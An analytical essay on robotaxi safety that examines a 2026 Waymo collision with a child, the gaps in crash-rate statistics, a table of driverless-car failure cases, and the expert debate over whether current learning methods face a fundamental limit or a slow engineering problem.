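On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to preliminary facts in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned onto 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite direction. The girl got out of the last one, moved towards its front and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead.

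The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, hit her with its front right and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road.

Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit the child. Waymo has also claimed that an attentive human driver would have hit her at a higher speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 0.7 seconds of hard braking, so she was probably in view for only about a second. Waymo's claim is plausible because many drivers would need longer than that to start braking.

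However, this comparison assumes that the human would also have approached at 17 mph. Parents were dropping off children, and a careful driver might have expected a child to come out from between the cars. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution in those conditions.

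The car might have avoided hitting her if it had been going slightly slower. At constant braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph therefore takes about the same distance as stopping from 15.9 mph (17² − 6² ≈ 15.9²), so a car doing 15 mph that braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped before reaching her. The speed limit in the school zone was 15 mph, but the zone ended about 40 feet before the crash site, where the limit was 25 mph.

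The car was therefore driving well below the legal speed limit, and many human drivers would probably have gone faster. Police also said the girl had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. The car may have done better than an average driver but worse than a careful one. Waymo's crash figures compare its cars only with the average for human drivers, which includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

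### What crash rates leave out

A robotaxi can create danger without hitting anyone. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that the IIHS study does not count illegally passing school buses, blocking emergency vehicles or parking in bike lanes. Crash rates also exclude the 40-minute delay a stopped Waymo caused an ambulance during San Francisco's power cut. A regulator would need separate measures of these failures, such as illegal passes per stopped school bus encountered.

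In November 2026, a Waymo stopped on railway tracks at a station in San Diego as the crossing gates came down. Two passengers got out, and the empty car reversed through a gate, according to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*. Nobody was hurt, so the incident would not affect Waymo's injury figures, although stopping on railway tracks could have killed people.

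The published rates also cover the whole service, including its remote staff and its choice of roads. Waymo calls remote assistance "part of the reason" it has been able to expand safely, but has not published how many crashes its agents prevent. Passengers can still use the rates to judge whether a ride is safe, since the staff come with the service, but the rates are a less reliable guide to how well the software would drive without that help.

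The figures also exclude freeways, so an 82% reduction in injury crashes does not conflict with California's decision to bar Waymo from them. The cities in the comparison get little snow. Waymo has not matched its cars' driving with human driving by time of day, which may make its cars look worse in the comparison. In Teoh and colleagues' study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, which suggests its cars drive more at night, when crashes are more common.

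Matthew Raifman, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that driverless cars are "likely quite safer than human drivers for most driving conditions", but only where they currently operate. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco said the best systems have fewer collisions than human drivers, but that nobody can yet say this of the whole industry.

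The record also combines many versions of Waymo's software, so a new fault may take a long time to show up in it. Waymo's cars have been in about one crash with a serious injury or death per 90 million miles. If a new release doubled that rate, there would still be only one such crash per 45 million miles. A faulty update in August 2025 changed how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses, but no collisions were reported as a result.

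Rare disasters are the hardest to rule out. A fault that caused a crash killing ten people once in every billion miles would add one death per 100 million miles, about nine-tenths of the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Yet there would be a 76% chance of no such crash in Waymo's first 271 million miles. The usual statistics also assume that crashes are independent, but an earthquake or a bad update could affect thousands of cars at once.

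## Fundamental limit or engineering problem

Waymo's cars have a low injury rate but have been recalled repeatedly. Neither fact shows whether the remaining failures come from a limit of current learning methods or from unfinished engineering work. Individual cases are more useful because, for most of them, an investigation or a company filing indicates which part of the system failed.

The table sorts the failures into six kinds. In a perception failure, the car does not detect or locate something. In an interpretation failure, it detects something but misjudges what it means or what it will do. In a priority failure, the car puts the wrong goal first. In a memory failure, it loses information it had. In a human fallback failure, the person who should help is inattentive, slow or wrong. In some cases, a fix also failed to hold.

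| Case | Where it failed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Interpretation, memory, human fallback | The software made no allowance for jaywalkers and discarded the woman's past movement; the operator was looking at her phone |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Perception, priority | The car recorded a side impact after hitting the woman with its front, then pulled over with her underneath |
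| Waymo, school buses, autumn 2025 | Priority, fix | The car put making way for the bus above staying stopped; violations continued after the update |
| Waymo, San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | Human fallback | Cars waited at dark signals for agents who had too many requests |
| Waymo, East Oltorf Street, January 2026 | Perception, human fallback | The car could not tell whether the bus's signals were on, and an agent wrongly answered "No" |
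| Waymo, flooded road, April 2026 | Priority | The car detected possibly impassable water and slowed instead of stopping |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, April to November 2026 | Interpretation, priority, fix | Cars failed to recognise closures or put other hazards first; more entered closed lanes after the June update |
| Waymo, police hand signal, May 2026 | Memory | The car stopped for an officer, then drove on after losing sight of them |
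| Tesla Cybercab, pavement, 2026 | Perception or interpretation | The car drove over a raised edge and across a pavement |
| Waymo, Interstate 280, November 2026 | Interpretation | The car tried to overtake patrol cars that were holding traffic back |

Some of these classifications are judgements. For example, Waymo did not state a cause for the flood failure and has not publicly explained how its software interpreted the patrol cars on Interstate 280.

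In at least five of the ten cases, the car had already detected the relevant person, bus, traffic light, water or officer, so better sensors would have made little difference. In many of the cases, the car also needed to wait until the bus folded its stop arm, the officer gave a new signal, or somebody checked under the car. A single camera image rarely shows whether such a wait is over. More caution would not solve every case, because the cars waited too long during the power cut.

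The faults differ in how long they went unnoticed. Waymo's school bus fault appeared with a software release in August 2025, and engineers identified it that October. According to the filing NHTSA published, the flood recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for four years before a car encountered deep enough water on a fast enough road.

### Three claims that people run together

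Arguments about whether driverless cars face a fundamental limit often mix up three claims:

1. Driverless cars of general scope, able to go wherever and whenever a competent person could drive, are impossible.
2. Such cars are possible, but nobody will get there just by enlarging present methods, meaning bigger networks trained on more driving.
3. Present methods can get there, but slowly and at great cost.

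Human drivers are a strong objection to the claim that driverless cars can never handle unexpected events, because they show that a physical system can drive almost anywhere with two eyes and modest training. None of the best-known critics clearly defends that claim. Koopman comes closest, in an article that promotes his book on AI safety. He writes that handling enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable is "easily a decade away. If it can be done at all." His practical concern is that rare events may be so numerous, and the world may change so fast, that catching enough of them never becomes feasible. He also thinks that remote assistants could make a driverless service safe even if that problem remains unsolved.

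Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field with a reputation to defend, doubts the current methods. In his 2023 essay, he asks "have we discovered the right technology to address edge cases" and suggests that developers should look for new methods if they have not.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, also wants a different method. *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful* (Gairola, 2026) quotes him as saying that self-driving cars cannot "teach themselves to drive in 20 hours of practice, like a 17-year-old". His start-up, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build an alternative, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

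Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, writing for Mobileye, combine the second and third claims. They say scaling is necessary but insufficient, and describe the cost of reaching very low error through scale alone as "a wall". But they also call the long tail "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools". Mobileye is developing such tools and presents them as the answer.

Andrej Karpathy expects a long engineering effort. He told Patel that self-driving cars are "nowhere near done", but he would call them done only when people no longer need to get a driving licence. He used to run Tesla's self-driving programme and considers its approach more scalable than Waymo's. Krzysztof Czarnecki, who heads a self-driving laboratory at the University of Waterloo in Canada, also thinks the technology needs many more nines of reliability. In AutoTrader.ca's *Edge Cases Are the Final Frontier for Self-Driving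 Vehicles* (2025), he predicts no Level 5 car, which could drive at all times and in all conditions, "for at least a decade or more".

Koopman and Czarnecki therefore predict about the same date for different reasons. A forecast of ten years or more is consistent both with slow engineering work and with a search for methods that nobody has found yet.

Company leaders mostly avoid the general question. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in a June 2025 interview that he avoids predicting when Level 5 will arrive. He prefers a simpler test, "either you need a human driver behind the wheel, or you don't", and Waymo's cars already pass it. Ashok Elluswamy of Tesla expects regulation to become the main obstacle in the first half of 2027. Alex Kendall, who runs the British company Wayve, has long argued that end-to-end learning can produce one system that drives many makes of car in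 many cities. All three companies need investors and customers to believe the remaining work is finite.

Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, has focused on the human fallback and wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff after a catastrophic failure. These rules would help under any of the three claims, because a company's cars can need hundreds of answers from remote staff at once even if its software improves every year.

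### Are the situations really open-ended?

The argument for a limit on present methods has three premises: the range of situations that matter on the road is open-ended; learned systems are reliable only near their training data; and rules, reasoning and remote help cannot cover the remaining situations at an acceptable cost.

Koopman writes that there are, "for practical purposes, an infinite number of edge cases". Some of his examples are local customs. In Pittsburgh, people reserve parking spaces with chairs, and a driver turning left may go ahead of oncoming traffic when the light turns green. Other examples arise on particular days, such as Halloween or the first day of school. Czarnecki's laboratory has collected about a thousand videos of odd events, including a three-seater sofa tied loosely to the roof of a car.

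Yet eight of the ten cases in the table involve things that learner drivers are expected to deal with: a pedestrian crossing mid-block, a school bus, a broken traffic light, a flood, cones, an officer's signal and a kerb. Only Cruise's sequence of two collisions and the rolling roadblock on Interstate 280 were unusual, though California's police use such roadblocks regularly. Most of the recorded failures so far happened in situations that engineers could have listed in advance.

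This does not refute the premise, because a fleet with both common and very rare weaknesses will reveal mainly the common ones in its first few hundred million miles. After engineers fix those, the rarer ones will make up a larger share of what remains.

A better reply is that a car does not need unlimited responses to handle unlimited situations. In Marcus's example, someone who has seen few parades can still work out that there are a lot of people in the road and that it makes sense to stop and wait. A car could do the same without a category for parades if it treated any unexplained crowd as a reason to wait. The Waymo in Dallas did something similar when it slowed for a man on the far side of the road, before an SUV threw him into the Waymo's path.

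But a general response works only if the car can tell when to use it and when to stop. A car that waits for any crowd to clear would be stuck outside a busy stadium for an hour. Even if there are only a few responses, choosing between them still depends on context, which is what makes these situations hard.

### How far learning carries beyond the training data

In a 2016 interview reproduced in his essay, Marcus said that driving systems were "just memorizing things". He doubted that a car tested among Palo Alto's relaxed drivers would cope with New York. Drago Anguelov, a Waymo vice-president, accepted a milder version of the point in a 2021 talk. He said that robust machine learning from almost no examples was still an open research problem, and that Waymo therefore combined learning with expert knowledge.

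The cars have since done better than memorising alone would allow. Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 270 million miles, even though nobody could have recorded in advance every arrangement of vehicles and pedestrians they met. On another developer's recordings, NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 also avoided collisions about as well as three models trained on those recordings, although the test was open-loop, meaning the model's decisions did not affect what happened next.

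A lack of similar training data could explain some of the cases, such as the closures Waymo's cars failed to recognise and possibly the rolling roadblock. It doesn't explain the hand-signal crash or the flood, because those cars had recognised the signal and detected the water but didn't respond correctly.

A defender of the limit can rightly reply that engineers also design priorities and memory around situations they have in mind. Uber's engineers did not plan for jaywalkers, and Cruise's did not plan for a person thrown from the next lane. But this broader premise applies to all engineering. Koopman points out that the aviation industry began by fixing problems as they appeared, and became safe through standards, independent checks and work on hazards that had not yet caused a crash. If driverless cars resemble early aircraft in this respect, they need better safety engineering, which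 companies can start on without a new theory of learning.

LeCun's comparison with a teenager is about how efficiently a system learns. In *World Models*, LeCun (2026) asks why AI can pass the bar exam but can't learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, as a teenager can. He was already making this comparison in February 2022, when Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) contrasted those 20 hours with the millions or billions of labelled examples that driving systems use.

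The comparison leaves out most of the teenager's training. A 17-year-old who has been awake for 15 hours a day has had about 93,000 hours of experience. That is close to the 80,000 hours of driving NVIDIA collected for Alpamayo-R1, but the teenager's hours taught general facts about objects, people and intentions. LeCun would agree, since he wants machines to acquire such knowledge first. Developers who start from a vision-language model are trying to provide it through text and pictures.

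Slow learning also matters less for a fleet than for a person, because a company can train one system and copy it to every car, whereas each teenager has to learn separately. Inefficient learning therefore makes common skills expensive to teach, but not impossible. It is a much bigger obstacle for events that occur only a few times in all the recorded data, because a company cannot simply buy more examples of them.

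LeCun objects more specifically that present systems act without being able to predict the results of their actions. He proposes a world model, which takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state, so that a machine can compare plans before acting. At Brown, he said that almost no systems that act in the world can do this, and called them "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Brown University). He was talking about AI in general, though, and many driving systems already have a narrow world model, since they predict where nearby road users will go and compare candidate paths.

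The crashes show how narrow a driverless car's predictions can be. Cruise's software did not predict where a collision in the next lane might throw the pedestrian, and Waymo's car in San Antonio drove into water that it had detected. Broader prediction might have helped in both cases, but a few extra rules might have too, so these crashes can't show that developers need LeCun's method.

The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that LeCun also cites the absence of Level 5 cars as evidence against present methods. But we would expect that absence in 2026 whether the methods had a limit or were just slow and expensive.

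### Filling the gap with rules, reasoning and people

Engineers can fix a fault quickly with a rule when they can state exactly what the car should do, such as keep obeying an officer it can no longer see. But rules also interact, so every added rule creates more combinations to test. In the school bus fault, two sensible rules conflicted only after Waymo changed how its software predicted other road users' behaviour.

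Writing out their reasoning has not yet enabled driving models to handle unexpected events reliably. In tests of Alpamayo-1.5, reversing the meaning of the model's written explanation changed the car's path far less than blanking its cameras did, so engineers cannot assume that a better explanation will produce better driving. These models are new, though, and the tests provide little evidence of how they will perform in a few years.

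Remote help is the part of the premise that depends most on cost. Karpathy told Patel that the industry has not removed the person but "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them". He called Waymo's service uneconomical but said he knew nothing about its specifics.

A rough calculation suggests that the agents' wages are not the main obstacle. If one staffed remote desk costs $30 an hour, remote help at Waymo's ratio of about one agent on duty for every 43 cars costs about 70 cents per car per hour. The imagined blackout needed 133 agents for 800 cars, and keeping that many on duty all the time would cost about $5 per car per hour. Putting a driver in every car at the same hourly rate would cost $30.

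The harm from a late or wrong answer is harder to limit. More staff would have shortened the queue during San Francisco's power cut, but they would not have corrected the agent who answered "No" in Austin. They also cannot help a car that sends no request.

The argument for a fundamental limit is therefore strongest when it concerns whether a car can detect that its usual behaviour no longer applies, rather than how many strange things it might meet on the road. Rules, reasoning and remote staff all depend on that detection. Koopman calls it "far from a solved problem", but nobody has shown that it can't be solved.

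### Total risk matters more than coverage

The opposing argument is that this is an engineering problem. It also has three premises: total risk matters, not how many kinds of event a car can handle; a car that doesn't know what to do can stop or ask for help; and engineers can find and fix failures faster than new ones appear.

The first is largely right. For each kind of event, the risk per mile is:

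risk = how often it occurs × the chance that the car mishandles it × the harm that results

A car's total risk is the sum of the risks from every kind of surprise, so it can be unprepared for a huge number of them and still be safe if that total is small. In the imagined world with 100,000 kinds of surprise, engineers had fixed only about 1% of them, and the car still went about 10,100 miles between surprises. If one surprise in 100 led to an injury crash, the car would have one such crash about every million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison have one about every 265,000 miles.

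Koopman, who doubts that developers can catch enough rare events, accepts this way of judging safety. He writes that the question was always whether the remaining risk is tolerable, not whether developers can catch every rare event. The disagreement is over how large the total remaining risk is, especially from severe events that no fleet has driven far enough to measure.

An average also leaves out things that people reasonably care about. Waymo reported no injuries from its cars' incidents in closed freeway lanes, but California still barred the cars from freeways. Road workers rely on drivers to respect a closure, and a low injury rate elsewhere in the city does little to reassure them if a fleet keeps driving through their cones. Total risk is a good test of whether the cars save lives overall, but regulators also enforce specific duties, such as respecting closures.

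The usual reply is that people fail at those duties too. On East Oltorf Street, five of the six vehicles that passed the stopped school bus were ordinary passenger vehicles. Before deciding on the December 2025 recall, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, according to the filing published by NHTSA, which includes no figures.

This shows that people disregard context too, but not that people and cars fail for the same reasons. A driver who passes a school bus may be distracted or in a hurry, and would probably recognise the signals if asked. The Waymo sent a question because its software could not determine whether the signals were on. A fine or a camera may change the driver's behaviour, but the software needs to be repaired.

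Software may be easier to improve than human drivers once engineers find the right fix. Austin's yearly total of illegal school bus passes has fallen by 30% to 42%, while Waymo reports no school bus citations since March 2026. If Waymo's report is accurate, its cars have improved more than the city's drivers, although the fix took more than one attempt.

Human drivers also encounter situations they have never seen before. Koopman writes that they "muddle through", partly because they understand the world well enough to extrapolate and partly because they notice that something feels wrong and reduce their exposure to risk while they work it out. Hogan did this at his first rolling roadblock by staying behind the patrol car. Human drivers don't always obey the rules, but a driverless car would have to be very good at noticing odd situations to match them.

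### Stopping and asking

The engineering argument is weakest where it assumes that a car can always stop or ask for help. In San Antonio, the car had reason to stop and didn't, and in Austin, a car asked for help and got the wrong answer. During the San Francisco power cut, cars did both and still got in the way of emergency crews. A stopped car is safe only if nobody needs the space and nothing is about to hit it, which is not the case on a railway crossing or in a live freeway lane.

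Defenders can reply that stopping only has to be less dangerous than carrying on, and that the car can reduce the risk by slowing early and choosing a better place to stop. This works well when a single car on a quiet street meets something it can't handle, but badly when hundreds of cars can't handle the same event at once.

Companies can reduce that risk by planning for it, as Waymo did when it began marking areas with power cuts and sending that information to its cars, but such measures cover only emergencies that somebody has anticipated.

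### Repairing failures faster than new ones appear

Waymo's repairs have had mixed results. The hand-signal update is too recent to judge. The school bus repair seems to have worked in the end, about five months after engineers identified the fault. The freeway problem began in April 2026 and was still unresolved at the end of November.

Updates can also introduce failures, as the August 2025 release did around school buses. An accurate measure of progress has to subtract the faults that updates create from the faults they remove.

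Waymo's fleet is growing. The number of driverless vehicles it recalled rose by 46% between December 2025 and November 2026, when it reached 4,488, according to Rivers. InsideEVs reports that Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. If each car drives as far as it does now, failures per mile would have to fall by 78% to keep the number of incidents level. The public, the fire service and regulators respond to the number of incidents as well as the rate.

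However, a bigger fleet reveals faults sooner. If each car drives 1,000 miles a week, a failure that occurs once in 100 million miles would turn up about every 22 weeks in today's fleet, but every five weeks in a fleet of 20,000. Engineers would get more than four times as many examples per year. Whether growth helps or hurts depends on how many situations each repair covers. If a repair for one closed lane also works for most others, engineers can use the extra examples to reduce failures quickly. If it works only for that arrangement of cones, incidents accumulate faster than repairs.

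The cases give some support to both arguments. The school bus citations appear to have stopped, which suggests that engineers can eventually fix failures in a well-defined duty with clear signals. Freeway closures have no standard appearance, and repairs did not carry over well enough from one closure to another. This pattern suggests that present methods can handle many rare situations one kind at a time, but may struggle with kinds that people recognise mainly by their purpose.

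### Observations that would separate the views

Three measurements would help to distinguish a limit on present methods from a slow engineering problem. Companies could collect all of them now.

| Observation | Expected if present methods have a limit | Expected if the problem is slow engineering | Public evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence after fixes | Similar failures keep returning in slightly different forms | Failures per encounter fall with each repair, including in forms not used to develop it | Freeway closures recurred; school bus citations appear to have stopped |
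| Remote requests per mile | Requests level off, or fall only because the cars miss more situations | Requests keep falling without more missed situations | Waymo says they have fallen considerably but gives no figures |
| A new city without retraining | Failures rise sharply | Failures rise a little, mainly because of local rules and customs | No published test with unchanged software |

Recurrence has to be measured per encounter, because a fleet that meets twice as many closures will probably have more incidents even if its software has improved. A company should also test each repair on examples its engineers never saw, since a repair that passes the original cases may work only on those. NHTSA's query into the school bus recall could produce the best evidence on recurrence, because the agency had already asked Waymo how often each vehicle encountered a stopped bus.

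Requests per mile can mislead because a company can reduce them by making its cars less cautious. The figure needs to appear alongside the number of times a car should have asked and didn't. If a company started at Cruise's 2023 rate of one request every four to five miles and halved that rate every year, it would need about ten years to reach one request every 5,000 miles.

The most direct test of Marcus's doubt about Palo Alto and New York would be how the software performs in a new city. According to AutoTrader.ca, Waymo takes a couple of years and billions of dollars to map and learn each city it enters. Waymo grew from ten markets in early 2026 to at least 13 that November, which suggests the process is now faster, but the company may be preparing several cities at once. Neither the AutoTrader.ca estimate nor the expansion shows how the software would perform without local preparation.

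A fair test would use unchanged software in a city that is absent from the training data, with a safety driver on board. If drivers intervened once every 1,000 miles in the home city, they would intervene about ten times in 10,000 miles. If the rate were ten times higher in the new city, they would intervene about a hundred times over the same distance. The test would be affordable. Tesla and Wayve have the most to gain from it, because both rely on one system working in many places. It would detect a broad drop in performance within weeks, but would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in ten million miles.
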